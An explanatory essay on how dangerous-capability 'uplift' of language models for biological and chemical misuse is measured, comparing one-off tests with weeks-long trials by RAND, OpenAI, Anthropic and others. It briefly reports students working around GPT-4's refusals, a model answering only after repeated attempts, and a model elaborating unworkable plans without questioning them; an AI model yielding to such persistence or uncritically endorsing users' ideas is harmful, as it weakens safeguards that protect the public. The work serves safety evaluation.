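# Weeks of human-AI collaboration versus one-off tests of dangerous capability

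## One-off tests, weeks of help, and how repeated attempts change the odds

AI developers, government institutes and university groups test large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to find out whether they could help a person do serious harm. The tests focus mostly on biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The results matter because developers have made promises that depend on them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes several of these promises. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic has promised to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Keeping either promise requires comparing what a person can do with the model to what the same person could do without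 it.

Real misuse of this kind would probably be slow. A person would work for weeks, fail often, and return to the model each time to report what had gone wrong. Here, "extended collaboration" means a person and a model working on one goal over many sessions, with the person reporting results back. Most tests are nothing like this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies of biological capability mostly gave the model a single query and marked the reply ("in silico" means on a computer, with no laboratory work). Researchers disagree about whether short tests make models look less helpful or more helpful than weeks of use would, and there are decent reasons on both sides.

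### Three kinds of test

A study of database repair offers a harmless illustration. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of test on the same four tasks. Each task was a query, a short program that pulls records out of a database. All four queries ran without an error message but returned the wrong records. One should have listed only customers whose preferred product was stocked at every filling station they had visited.

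A single-shot probe scores one model answer to one question, with no human follow-up. Sullivan and colleagues gave the faulty queries to three GPT models, ran each combination of model, prompt and task ten times, and counted an answer as right if the repaired query returned the same rows as a reference query. Results varied by task and model, but GPT-5.4 was right 90 to 100% of the time when the prompt asked it to debug. A standalone model score like this, with no person involved, measures what the model can produce for someone who has already stated the problem well. The test is cheap to run, and anyone can repeat it on newer models.

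In a one-session task, a model, alone or with a person, works on one task in one sitting. Sullivan and colleagues gave sixteen people, half of them near-beginners with databases, a 90-minute session each. Participants could use ChatGPT and a search engine on three of the four queries, with a 20-minute limit per query. They finished 32 of 43 attempts and got 23 right. These results also reflect what a probe leaves out, especially the time people needed to understand the problem. Participants spent a median of 5.5 minutes working out what the query did and should do, and little more than one minute repairing it.

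An uplift study compares people using AI with similar people using other resources, usually the internet. Uplift is how much better the people with AI do, and the group without AI is the control arm. In the database study, the same people served as their own comparison by each attempting one query with only a search engine. They finished 5 of those 16 attempts and got one right. Sullivan and colleagues call the comparison between the two conditions exploratory because each person did three tasks with the model and one without, and they decline to compare correctness at all.

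An uplift study may last one hour or two months, so a finding of "uplift" or "no uplift" means little unless the reader knows how long participants had.

### Uplift as a number

The usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose it as the main metric for dangerous capabilities and write it as U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H that of people alone. A value of 1 means that AI made no difference, a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with it, and a value below 1 means that they did worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

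The ratio is easy to misread. In the database study it is about 2.4 if success means finishing (74% against 31%) and about 8.6 if success means a correct repair (53% of attempts against 6%). The larger figure depends on a single correct answer in the search-only condition, and one more would have halved it. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made an incapable person capable, and want it to trigger the closest scrutiny. That seems right when the true baseline is zero, but in a small trial the control arm may score zero by chance.

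Some studies report an odds ratio, which compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). It is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the two differ more when success is common. For example, success rates of 50% and 25% give a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 3. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, and label the interval around that number as an odds-ratio interval. Their adjusted accuracy figures, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, give a risk ratio of roughly 3.4.

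The choice of comparison group also changes what the result means. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the AI developer ran before releasing its model Beam. Twenty people drew up plans on paper for a dangerous biological project, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a competing model. This comparison suits the question of what releasing Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available. Reflection also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which is hard to draw from a trial in which everybody had a model. The company says that the result is not statistically significant and that one participant was a marked outlier.

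Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed the model's answer along. They also suggest measuring this with the synergy ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which exceeds 1 only when people with AI beat both people alone and the model alone. In the database study, people did much better with the model than without it, but S was still well under 1 because they made a correct repair in only 53% of attempts, far less often than GPT-5.4 did alone.

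### The case that short tests understate help, and the case that they overstate it

One-off tests may understate dangerous capability because anyone who can ask a model once can ask again, ask what a term means, or describe what happened when they followed the advice. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for planning routine DNA assembly, lists this among its limitations. It tests one request and one reply, whereas scientists often use models over many turns, in which a model could ask what materials are available, revise a plan after feedback and respond to results. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that people could converse with several models for hours, troubleshooting, learning and refining their plans. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) noted that existing platforms mainly supported single-session studies, and called the lack of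 ways to follow people over longer periods a critical gap.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a person starts from where the tester's question left off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write many benchmark questions, in technical language, and that readers then take the scores as a forecast of how useful the model would be to novices. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice that an answer is wrong, and may not know which follow-up question would expose the error. Drawing out the best help a model can give is a skill called elicitation, and in a benchmark the testers supply it by writing good questions.

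In the database study, 60 prompts included or referred to a query. In 33 of them, people gave the model nothing else, neither a description of what the query should do nor the layout of the database. In five, they gave it all the information they had. Nine of the 32 finished repairs were wrong, though the people submitting them had access to a model that could fix these queries at least nine times in ten. Some people deliberately limited the model's help. In seven prompts, they told it to hold back the answer (one asked for "just a small hint"), and five of those prompts came from undergraduates, who perhaps wanted to learn something. Someone who cared only about the result would have less reason to do this. The study is therefore good evidence that people can leave a great deal of a model's ability unused, but weaker evidence about how much a motivated wrongdoer would leave unused.

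Other studies have found similar results. *ChatBench* (2025) compared the scores of models answering alone with those of people answering in conversation with them. A gap of 25 percentage points between a strong model and a weak one shrank to 5 points in one of the conditions with users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites an experiment in which fifteen leading models performed about 39% worse on average, across six kinds of writing and coding-style generation task, when they received equivalent instructions over several turns instead of all at once. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them.

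The 39% drop measures the effect of giving a request in pieces. It doesn't measure what happens when someone returns on Thursday with Wednesday's failed result, which is information they didn't have when they first asked. The database study and *ChatBench* cover short exchanges, so they show that people use models badly at the start, but not whether they still do in the third week. Much of the argument that one-off tests understate capability describes what users could do with more time, rather than measuring what they did. *Reality Check* (2025) calls the neglect of how people use and act on AI output arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks, and that neglect could lead to error in either direction.

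Both errors can occur at once, for different people. Hong and colleagues, who ran an eight-week laboratory trial, write that benchmarks may overestimate the value of models to untrained novices, while their own trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. Both errors can also occur in a single test. Reflection says that its paper exercise did not capture troubleshooting, laboratory skill or tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The exercise could therefore miss both the help a model might have given with troubleshooting and a lack of tacit knowledge that might have stopped the person anyway.

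### What more time could change

People with more time can retry tasks they fail. In a one-off test, a wrong answer is final, whereas Hong and colleagues let participants attempt each task as often as they liked. Retries also help people without AI, and the calculation below shows how much that matters.

A model might use the information from a failed attempt to work out what went wrong, but the evidence on whether models do this well is mixed. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) studies a benign case, in which experiments switch off genes in rounds to learn which ones matter and a model chooses the genes for the next round. It cites Gupta and colleagues, who found that several model-based agents did about equally well with or without real feedback, and Wainrib and colleagues, who found that sufficiently capable models benefit a lot from it. *Biology-in-the-loop* repeated the test by showing models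 which genes had already been tried while hiding the outcomes, and found that models from several families did better when they could see the outcomes. Those outcomes were clean labels, however. A novice whose procedure has failed may have only a vague description or a poor photograph to offer, and may describe the wrong thing.

Over several weeks, people learn about both the subject and how to question a model. Vaccaro and colleagues list repeated use, which lets users learn and adapt, among the conditions most likely to amplify harmful capability, and recommend that studies deliberately vary it. The control group also learns, from textbooks, videos and its own mistakes.

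More time also lets people cross-check answers by putting one question to several models and comparing the replies. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants a choice of models for this purpose. Cross-checking helps when the models make different mistakes, but if they all have the same gap, their agreement makes a wrong answer look more reliable than it is.

Wrong advice can also persist. Once a person has built a plan on a mistaken recommendation, they ask the model further questions as if it were right, and each retry repeats the mistake. In the eight-week trial, Hong and colleagues found from the chat records that models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. A one-off test would have marked each of those answers wrong once, but it could not have shown how long somebody went on acting on one.

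People also get discouraged. In the database study, participants gave up on 5 of 16 attempts with only a search engine and on 3 of 43 with the model. They also reported less frustration with the model, so it may have helped them keep going over 90 minutes. That effect may not last, because in Hong and colleagues' trial, participants' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth. Those participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol. Someone acting alone has neither but may have stronger motives, so it is hard to say whether they would be more or less likely to give up.

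### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic behind some of these effects.

Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 0.4 for someone with AI and 0.3 for someone without. With one attempt at each step, the chance of finishing is 0.4⁵, or about 1.0%, with AI and 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, without it, a risk ratio of 4.2.

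Now allow several attempts at each step. Write p for the chance that one attempt succeeds, k for the number of attempts allowed and n for the number of steps. All k attempts at a step fail with probability (1−p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^k, and the chance of getting through every step is

(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

With four attempts at each step, someone with AI gets past a step 87% of the time, compared with 76% for someone without it. The chance of getting past five steps in a row is then about 50% with AI and 25% without, a ratio of about 2.0.

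| Attempts allowed per step | Success with AI | Success without AI | Risk ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.24% | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 3.5% | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 25.3% | 2.0 | 24.6 |
| 8 | 91.9% | 74.3% | 1.2 | 17.6 |

With every extra attempt, success rates rise and the ratio of success with AI to success without it falls. A one-off test of these imaginary people would therefore overstate the ratio and greatly understate how many eventually succeed. Among a thousand people who tried, AI would add about eight successes when the ratio is 4.2 and nearly 250 when it is 2.0, so the second situation is clearly worse in terms of harm. By eight attempts, most people without AI are succeeding too, and the gap in percentage points has started to close.

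Now suppose that at one step the model gives half of its users bad advice that they never abandon, so they cannot finish however often they try. The other half still finish about 50% of the time, so success across all AI users drops to about 25%, and they no longer have an advantage over people without AI. With one attempt per step, the same error would cut the AI users' success from 1.0% to 0.5%, which is still about twice the rate of people without AI. The error halves the ratio between the two groups in both cases, but the ratio is smaller to begin with when people have more attempts.

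The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that a failure on Monday doesn't change the odds on Tuesday. The persistent error is one way this assumption can fail. At the extreme, 0.4 and 0.3 might be the shares of people who can do a given step, rather than the odds that one attempt succeeds. In that case, 40% of AI users can do the step, and the rest would fail even after a year of trying. The comparison then stays at 1.0% against 0.24% however long the project lasts.

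Learning breaks the assumption in the other direction. Suppose AI users improve with each failure, so that their chances on successive attempts are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, while people without AI stay at 0.3. After four attempts per step, the overall chance of success is about 83% with AI and 25% without, a ratio of 3.3 instead of the formula's 2.0. But if people without AI also improve by 0.1 each time, they reach about 64%, and the ratio is only 1.3. The ratio therefore depends heavily on whether people learn more from each failure with a model than with a search engine, which a test that stops at the first answer cannot measure.

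Speed could matter just as much. A model might leave the success rate of each attempt at 30% but save its users enough reading and preparation time to make six attempts in the weeks in which others make four. Its users would then have about a 53% chance of finishing, compared with 25% for the others. A test that allowed each person one attempt would show no uplift.

The number of attempts also affects what a trial can detect. With two groups of 75, roughly the size of those in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and the original probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, we would expect fewer than one success in each group if participants had one attempt per step. In about 45% of such trials, at least one AI user would succeed and nobody in the control group would. That gives an infinite ratio and would raise the flag that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, even though the true ratio is 4.2. In about another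 46%, no AI user would succeed, and the trial would look like evidence of safety. With four attempts per step, we would expect about 37 successes among AI users and 19 in the control group, enough to detect a difference and make a fair estimate of its size.

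## The planning exercises RAND and OpenAI published in 2024

The first public studies to compare people using a model with people using only the internet, on tasks related to biological weapons, appeared in January 2024. One came from the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, and the other from OpenAI. The year before, Soice and colleagues had given chatbots to three small groups of students without scientific training, and concluded that models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*). That exercise had no control group, so it could not show what the chatbots added.

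Much stronger models have since replaced the 2023 models that RAND and OpenAI tested, so the results are out of date. The study designs are still worth comparing, because RAND's participants worked for seven weeks and OpenAI's for a few hours.

### RAND: teams of three for seven weeks

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attackers. The 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, worked in teams of three. The suggested mix for each team was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Each team wrote a plan for a biological attack to suit one of four fictional groups, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company.

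The main comparison had twelve teams, three for each of the four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and another model, LLM B. The report does not name either model. Every team had seven calendar weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member, or 240 hours per team.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored separately, then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest score on each plan, and scored again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which penalises uneven plans. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets about 2.2.

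| Access | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |

On average, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. The LLM A teams did slightly better than the internet-only teams and the LLM B teams did worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to act on. Results varied widely by scenario. In one, the LLM A team scored 1.23 points higher than the internet-only team, and in another it scored 1.20 points lower.

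A team's makeup seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of the fifteen teams. The third team knew language models very well but had no biological or operational background, and it scored 5.24, the highest. That team had started late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by a little over half a point on average. With the same deduction it would have scored about 4.7, less than the 5.11 that an LLM A team achieved in an easier scenario. From the chat logs and interviews, Mouton and colleagues concluded that the late team did well because its members read the academic literature carefully,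 and that the model contributed little.

One of the earliest public studies already ran for weeks, but it was not quite extended collaboration, because the participants only wrote plans and had no results to report back. The experts scored only the finished plans, so the scores do not show whether a model became more or less useful over the weeks. The only hint comes from members of an LLM B team, who said that "as you increase time with [the model], you need to do more fact checking". If that was typical, longer use brought more checking as well as more help.

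### OpenAI: one hundred people for up to five hours

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time.

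Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. Each task covered a different agent and process, so that no participant would come away with a complete plan. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes, and the median participant finished in a little over three hours. Only two of the 100 participants ran out of time.

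Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer on a ten-point scale. The accuracy score measured whether the answer included the key steps, and the completeness score whether it included the details needed to carry them out. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. The differences in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no sign that the model saved time or made the tasks feel easier.

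The gain in completeness may partly reflect writing habits. OpenAI points out that models produce long, detailed answers, whereas people who search the web do not always write down everything they find. For accuracy, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Walsh (2024) notes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would therefore score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

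### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for running many tests. Its researchers had tested each measure separately for each task and each group, and when people run many tests, some will look significant by luck. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten tests would have to meet a threshold of 0.5%. The researchers added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only that measure, because they would not have needed the correction.

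Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was wrong here. He wrote that researchers use it to guard against fishing through many unrelated results for an interesting one, but this study had one obvious question from the start, whether the model made people more accurate. He added that a non-significant result with 25 people in each condition cannot show that the model had no effect.

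Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He notes that experts with the model did better on all five tasks, and compares this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the half with GPT-4 happened to include better biologists, they would probably have been ahead on every task even without the model. He also points out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with the model reached a score of 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. That is a risk ratio of 4, but it is based on only five people. If the model made no difference and those five were going to reach 8 anyway, at least four of them would be in the model group about 17% of the time.

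Marcus seems to be right on the main point. Accuracy was the central measure, and combining the five tasks into one score is a natural way to test it. But a test chosen after seeing the data is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance, and Marcus himself asks for a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test. OpenAI's researchers partly agree with him. They write that the usual methods are designed to avoid false positives, whereas in this field a missed danger could do much more harm than a false alarm.

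Dropping the correction would make it more likely that the gain was real, but it would not make the gain larger. OpenAI's researchers said they did not know how large an increase would be dangerous, and the argument about the threshold does not help answer that question.

### Did refusals hide what the models could do?

The most common objection to the RAND result is that the models often declined to help. Mouton and colleagues report from the chat logs that LLM A refused many detailed questions, after which its users went back to the internet. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". The RAND researchers think this probably explains why the LLM A teams and the internet-only teams scored about the same. If so, the exercise was partly comparing two groups that both relied on the internet, and would have found little difference however much LLM A knew.

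But I don't think the objection explains the whole result, because LLM B discussed the scenarios more readily, and the teams using it did worse than those with no model.

One LLM B team said it got the information it needed from the model, yet its plan scored the lowest of the twelve in the main comparison. Refusals cannot explain why teams that got answers failed to benefit from them. Mouton and colleagues suggest that the LLM B teams may have accepted inaccurate answers or lost time checking them, and that the model slowed people down by giving useful material in small pieces.

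Whether refusals are a flaw in the study also depends on the question it is used to answer. RAND asked whether the models available in summer 2023 made an attack more feasible than the internet already did. Refusals were part of how those models behaved, so they belong in the results. They are a problem for anyone who wants to know what a model could contribute without its safeguards, and Mouton and colleagues say they did not examine such models.

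A single-shot test also counts a refusal as no help at all. One LLM B team, however, reported that the model sometimes took four or five attempts to answer, which its members found slow. Over seven weeks, a refusal like that is a delay, so a test that records only the first reply could make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

OpenAI tried to avoid refusals by giving its experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. For security reasons, the students got the standard version, and some of them spent a fair amount of time trying to work around its safeguards. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'. The forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* therefore argues that the study probably underestimated how much GPT-4 could help students.

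That is plausible, but refusals would have had to lower scores a lot to account for the whole gap between students and experts. The 25 students with the model gave about 125 answers, and the search found 30 conversations with a refusal. Even if each of those conversations affected a different answer, each would have had to lower the score by about 2.6 points out of ten for the students to have otherwise matched the experts' gain of 0.88. This rough estimate leaves out questions that students never asked because they expected a refusal. It also assumes that students could have gained as much as experts, who may have asked better questions. Since the two groups differed in both expertise and model, the study's results cannot separate these explanations.

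### Comparing the two designs

A RAND participant could spend sixteen times as long on the exercise as an OpenAI participant, yet RAND found no gain and OpenAI found a small one. This does not show that the benefit of a model disappears with time, because OpenAI lists several other differences that might explain the results, including its larger sample, its scoring rubric, its use of individuals instead of teams and the less restricted model it gave to experts. Nearly all of OpenAI's participants also finished early, so they had little use for more time on the tasks as set. Those tasks were short, specific questions with prepared marking schemes, whereas RAND's teams had to choose an approach, divide up the work and produce a whole plan.

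RAND's format is closer to what a real group would have to do, but it makes a small effect harder to detect. The teams made different assumptions about their goal, and one internet-only team used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario. Mouton and colleagues estimate that their exercise could detect a change of about one point in viability, several times larger than the difference they observed. OpenAI's narrower tasks gave cleaner comparisons but left out the work of turning separate answers into a plan.

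Access to models also depended on who ran the study. OpenAI could remove refusals because it owned GPT-4. Walsh notes that non-profit and academic researchers cannot count on getting modified or unreleased models, while a company that tests its own product faces suspicion of a conflict of interest. The two studies were also not fully independent. Gryphon Scientific supplied 18 of RAND's participants and two of its eight scorers, and it wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks. Peppin and colleagues found that Gryphon had taken part in all three early studies they reviewed that included an internet comparison.

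Neither study measured whether participants could carry out what they had written. OpenAI meant its completeness score to capture tacit information, but know-how that people can write down in a 30-minute answer is, almost by definition, not very tacit. A higher score could mean that the participant understood more, or only that they had copied a longer answer. RAND's experts judged whole plans and could penalise a step that sounded right but did not fit the rest. But a plan that scored 4 on their scale rather than 3 would still have been unworkable, though slightly less so.

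Like Reflection's paper exercise, these two exercises could therefore miss both a model's help with troubleshooting and a participant's lack of practical skill. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how easily participants found dangerous material online. Because bioterrorism has historically been rare, they thought laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the obstacle.

### What the authors concluded, and what changed afterwards

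Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the models available in summer 2023. This goes further than their main result, a lack of significant difference between small numbers of teams. They were more careful elsewhere, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk" and that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and treated its finding as inconclusive, although its researchers thought the unrestricted version might help experts find information. The forum post's title, in which OpenAI "also finds no effect", therefore overstates the study's finding.

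By the end of 2024, researchers were interpreting the evidence differently. Peppin and colleagues, writing in December, concluded from the human studies that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed, and said they knew of no study linking better access to information with success at the later, physical steps. A month later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put more weight on benchmarks, where models had improved substantially since May 2024, and warned that it was becoming harder to rule out large-scale risks from models in the near future. Part of the disagreement came from timing, because the human trials had used 2023 models while the benchmark scores came from newer ones.

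OpenAI's expectations changed within eighteen months. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk level in its safety framework, particularly because they might help people with little scientific training. The company wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological threat to occur before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

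Some planning trials in 2025 and 2026 found larger gains with newer models. The eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues had novices do the physical work as well, which began to fill the gap that Peppin and colleagues had identified.

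## Written-plan trials of 2025 and 2026: Anthropic and a study of 527 teams

Anthropic ran several of these newer trials on its own Claude models. It reports them in system cards, the documents it publishes with each model to describe its testing, and has used the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Amazon researchers later ran a far larger trial, with 527 participants. In all of these trials, people wrote plans but did not carry them out, and nobody had more than a few days.

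### Two days with Claude 4

Under its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model needed the stronger protections of level 3 (ASL-3) if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, but no advice on how to use it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps.

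The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points. Anthropic divides each model group's average by the control group's to get an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably weaker than the released one. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 under the same rubric.

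These figures are ratios of average marks, not risk ratios. Every participant made at least one critical failure, so a risk ratio for workable plans would be zero divided by zero.

Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but the company considered it too close to that threshold to rule out ASL-3. The trial probably could not have reached the upper threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score of 100% would have given an uplift of only 4. The result could therefore reassure Anthropic or leave it in doubt, but it could hardly have shown clear danger.

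The trial was one of several reasons Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process. Opus 4 also did much better than Sonnet 3.7 on automated virology tasks. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with the weaker ASL-2 protections. The ASL-3 protections included classifiers, programs that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content.

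Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results as an update to the RAND exercise, which it describes as similar in design. Better models probably explain much of the difference in results, but the designs were not that similar. RAND's teams had seven weeks and models that could refuse, while Anthropic's participants had two days and a model without safeguards. The shorter trial also gave people without AI less time to catch up, which could have raised the ratio. Anthropic calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies" and lists the attacker's persistence among the things they leave out.

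### Trials with doctoral biologists

A different trial tested whether Claude could help highly trained people. Anthropic used it at the time to look for signs of ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Deloitte's rubric included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure.

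People using Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, 1.97 times the control group's average. In an earlier round, people using Opus 4 averaged 0.498, 1.82 times their own control group's average. Average critical failures fell from 8.36 with Opus 4 to 5.8 with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average score more than twice the control group's, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. Opus 4.5 met neither threshold, though it came very close to the first.

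The Opus 4 groups also had two days, while the Opus 4.5 groups had four, which Anthropic says is why the later control group scored higher. Dividing the model users' scores by the uplifts gives control scores of roughly 0.27 and 0.34. Measured against the two-day control group, the Opus 4.5 users would have had an uplift of about 2.4, well over the threshold. That comparison would be unfair because the Opus 4.5 users also had more time, but it shows that whether a model crosses a fixed ratio can depend on how long the control group gets. The gap between model users and controls grew from about 0.22 to 0.33 while the ratio barely changed, much as it would if the extra time helped both groups.

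The trial continued in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to that model's card, Anthropic gave every participant 16 hours, spread over four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and three days in the later ones. Six people used only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve used Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The best plan written with each model had two. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and all but two participants' plans had at least four critical failures.

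Anthropic puts the average for Opus 4.5 at 5.6 in this card and 5.8 in the earlier one, without explaining the change. The newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on either figure. Its users had one less day over which to spread their hours, but with ten people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also lowered the threshold for a notable result from an average below 4.5 critical failures to one below 1.8. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold. Anthropic had warned that it might revise that threshold, which it considered highly conservative, and there is a good case for a stricter one, because a plan with four critical failures would still fail. By then the company had also reclassified the trial as a test of help with known weapons (a threshold it calls CB-1), and it was already applying the matching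 safeguards to Mythos Preview. The lower threshold therefore probably made little practical difference, but it makes progress hard to follow from one card to the next.

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times with extra tools and no person involved. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than people using the same model. This is the AI-alone comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for, and by this measure the biologists added nothing on average. The written format may be part of the reason, since participants have no results to report to the model.

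### Shorter exercises and more expert judgement

In 2026 Anthropic focused more on a higher threshold, CB-2, which covers models that could help expert-backed groups create weapons with effects far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ten biologists with PhD-level training up to 16 hours to construct a catastrophic scenario, and outside experts graded their reports. No plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. The graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

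Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate Mythos Preview from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several said it could compress weeks of reading into one session. Several also thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may just find it harder to spot errors outside their own field. Ratings like these measure how helpful the model seemed, which may be very different from how helpful it was in a subject the user didn't know well.

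For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic replaced the individual planners with five teams of three, each combining biological, AI and operational expertise. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but experts found critical gaps in every plan.

The strongest evidence of higher-level capability came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from disease. Six PhD-level biologists each teamed up with someone experienced in using language models. Three of the teams had specialist knowledge of plant disease, but two of the three generalist teams beat all of them. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No team did the exercise without AI, so the time saved rests on the graders' estimate. The ranking is also weak evidence, because generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time even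 if the two groups were equally good.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in September for Mythos 5.1, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The Anthropic card reports that graders still could not reliably tell specialist teams from generalist teams, and that the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. The most likely reading of both rounds is that the model removes much, but not all, of a specialist's advantage. For example, specialists noticed a trade-off that the model had missed.

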